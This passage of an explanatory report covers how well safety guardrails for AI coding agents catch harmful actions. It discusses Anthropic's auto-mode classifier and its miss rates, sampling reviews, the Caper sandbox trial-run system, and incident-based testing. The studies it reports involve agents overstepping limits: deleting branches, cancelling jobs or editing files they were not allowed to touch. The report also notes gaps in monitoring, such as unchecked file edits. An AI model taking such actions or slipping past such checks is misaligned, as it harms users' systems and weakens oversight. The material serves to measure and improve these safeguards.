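This result is weak evidence about the guardrail, because nearly every attack failed even without it. With auto mode's checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The testers could learn more about the classifier by running the same 72 scenarios on a weaker agent that the attacks often fooled.

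### Why did an independent test find an 81% miss rate?

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that were clear about the goal but often vague about its limits. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of computer maintenance: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

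An agent using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model judged whether each action stayed within the rule, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. The results were:

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, which auto mode doesn't check | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
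| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from what each test counted. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without calling the classifier because it assumes users can review them later. In this test, some of those files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so an edit could change items the agent was not allowed to touch. The language model judged 51 of the 93 file edits unsafe. An evaluation of the classifier alone would leave these edits out, but users care about the whole system.

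Most of the gap remains among the actions that the classifier checked. It blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Some safe actions counted more than once because the agent retried them after a block, which inflates the second figure. The classifier lacked the information to do much better because it doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls. For example, if two jobs have similar names, it may be unable to tell which one belongs to the user.

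The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items close together, and they write that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's. The 52 real failures include whatever mix of clear and ambiguous cases employees happened to notice. If a classifier misses 10% of clear failures and 70% of ambiguous ones, its overall miss rate is 17% when about one failure in eight is ambiguous and 40% when half are.

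The situations are realistic, since Anthropic's own examples of past incidents include an agent told to clean up old branches and another told to cancel a job. An independent test like this is therefore useful for finding a weakness, but developers need a sample of real use to learn how often it matters. The results describe the system as of April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about code repositories, which should help with branches but probably not with jobs on a shared cluster.

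### Reviewing a random sample of decisions

Developers can look for harmful actions that a guardrail missed by having people label a random sample of the actions it allowed, as social media companies do with posts. They should also label a sample of blocked actions to measure precision. This takes many labels, though the two-stage design can reduce the number.

Suppose a million actions reach a guardrail with the error rates Anthropic reported, and one in 1,000 is dangerous:

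| Decision | Actions | Dangerous | Labels needed to find one dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages flagged it, so it was blocked | 4,826 | 830 | 6 |
| First stage flagged it, second allowed it | 81,023 | 104 | 779 |
| First stage allowed it | 914,151 | 66 | 13,851 |

About 60% of the misses are among the 8% of actions on which the two stages disagreed. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these would find about 13 misses, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 actions that the first stage allowed. They should still read some of the allowed actions, because those contain the dangers that neither stage can detect. If they found no misses in 10,000 of them, there could still be up to 274 among the 914,151, by the 3/n rule for samples without a violation. The shares of misses come from Anthropic's 52 cases, so they are very rough.

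File edits that skip the classifier need a separate sample, since neither stage scores them. Reviewers also need permission to read people's code and requests. If they see only sessions from users who consent, the sample may leave out the companies with the most sensitive systems, where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Running the command in a copy

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from a log what a command would have done. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for removing temporary files. Each project defines what the command removes, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

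Their system, Caper, saves a copy of an isolated container's state before running each command there with no network connection. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether the command tried to connect to another computer. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

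Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent could cause harm. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a tool that does its job but also destroys a file. Each of these had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on the safe version was a false alarm.

| System | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
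|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing a command's effects helped mainly by reducing false alarms. When the language model had to predict the effects instead, harm in the 102 tasks fell to 3.9%, but the system blocked 62% of the safe twins. With the observed effects, it blocked only one of the 102 safe twins. The trial runs added only about half a second for an allowed command and a second and a half for a blocked one.

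The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on a model from OpenAI, so the figures for auto mode are not miss rates for the product people use. The comparison inside Claude Code is still fair, since both guardrails used that model and the same agent.

A trial run also shows what a blocked command would have done. A payment company can learn this about a blocked payment only by releasing it and accepting any loss. A developer with few failure examples could save the effects of every blocked command and use them to check the guardrail's decisions and test later versions.

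The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. If a command would delete a database on another company's servers, the trial run can show the attempt to connect but not the deletion. Many of the most serious failures are of this type. A program could also behave differently the second time it runs. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

### Turning incidents into tests

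Developers can turn failures that got past every check into test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes building new evaluations from unwanted behavior that existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. When OpenAI recreated some of those situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the remaining misses to be minor.

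Tests on past incidents are realistic and check that a known problem has not returned. But developers fix the guardrail in response to each incident, so a rising score on those incidents may show only that the fixes worked. To estimate the miss rate on new failures, developers could test each version only on incidents that happened after they finished building it. Each version would then have very few test cases, so they would have to combine results from several versions to get a usable estimate.

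Incident collections also depend on someone noticing the harm. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI can find failures that nobody reported. Language models search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or frustrated, then check whether the assistant did something wrong. The assistant was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one case, a user asked for a small spreadsheet program to delete some data. The request was ambiguous, and the program deleted entire rows without a warning or a backup.

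The method can find types of failure that developers had not thought to look for, but it would miss most individual failures. Suppose users' moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and 4% of those conversations contain a rule violation, compared with 2% of the others. Reviewers who read only the conversations where moods worsened would find violations twice as fast as they would in the others, but would see less than a tenth of the total.

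Relying on user reactions to find failures would probably work less well for agents. A user who leaves an agent running overnight does not react to each step and may never learn that the agent read a file it should not have. A guardrail that blocks a harmful deletion also prevents the complaint about it, just as blocking a fraudulent payment prevents the customer's dispute.
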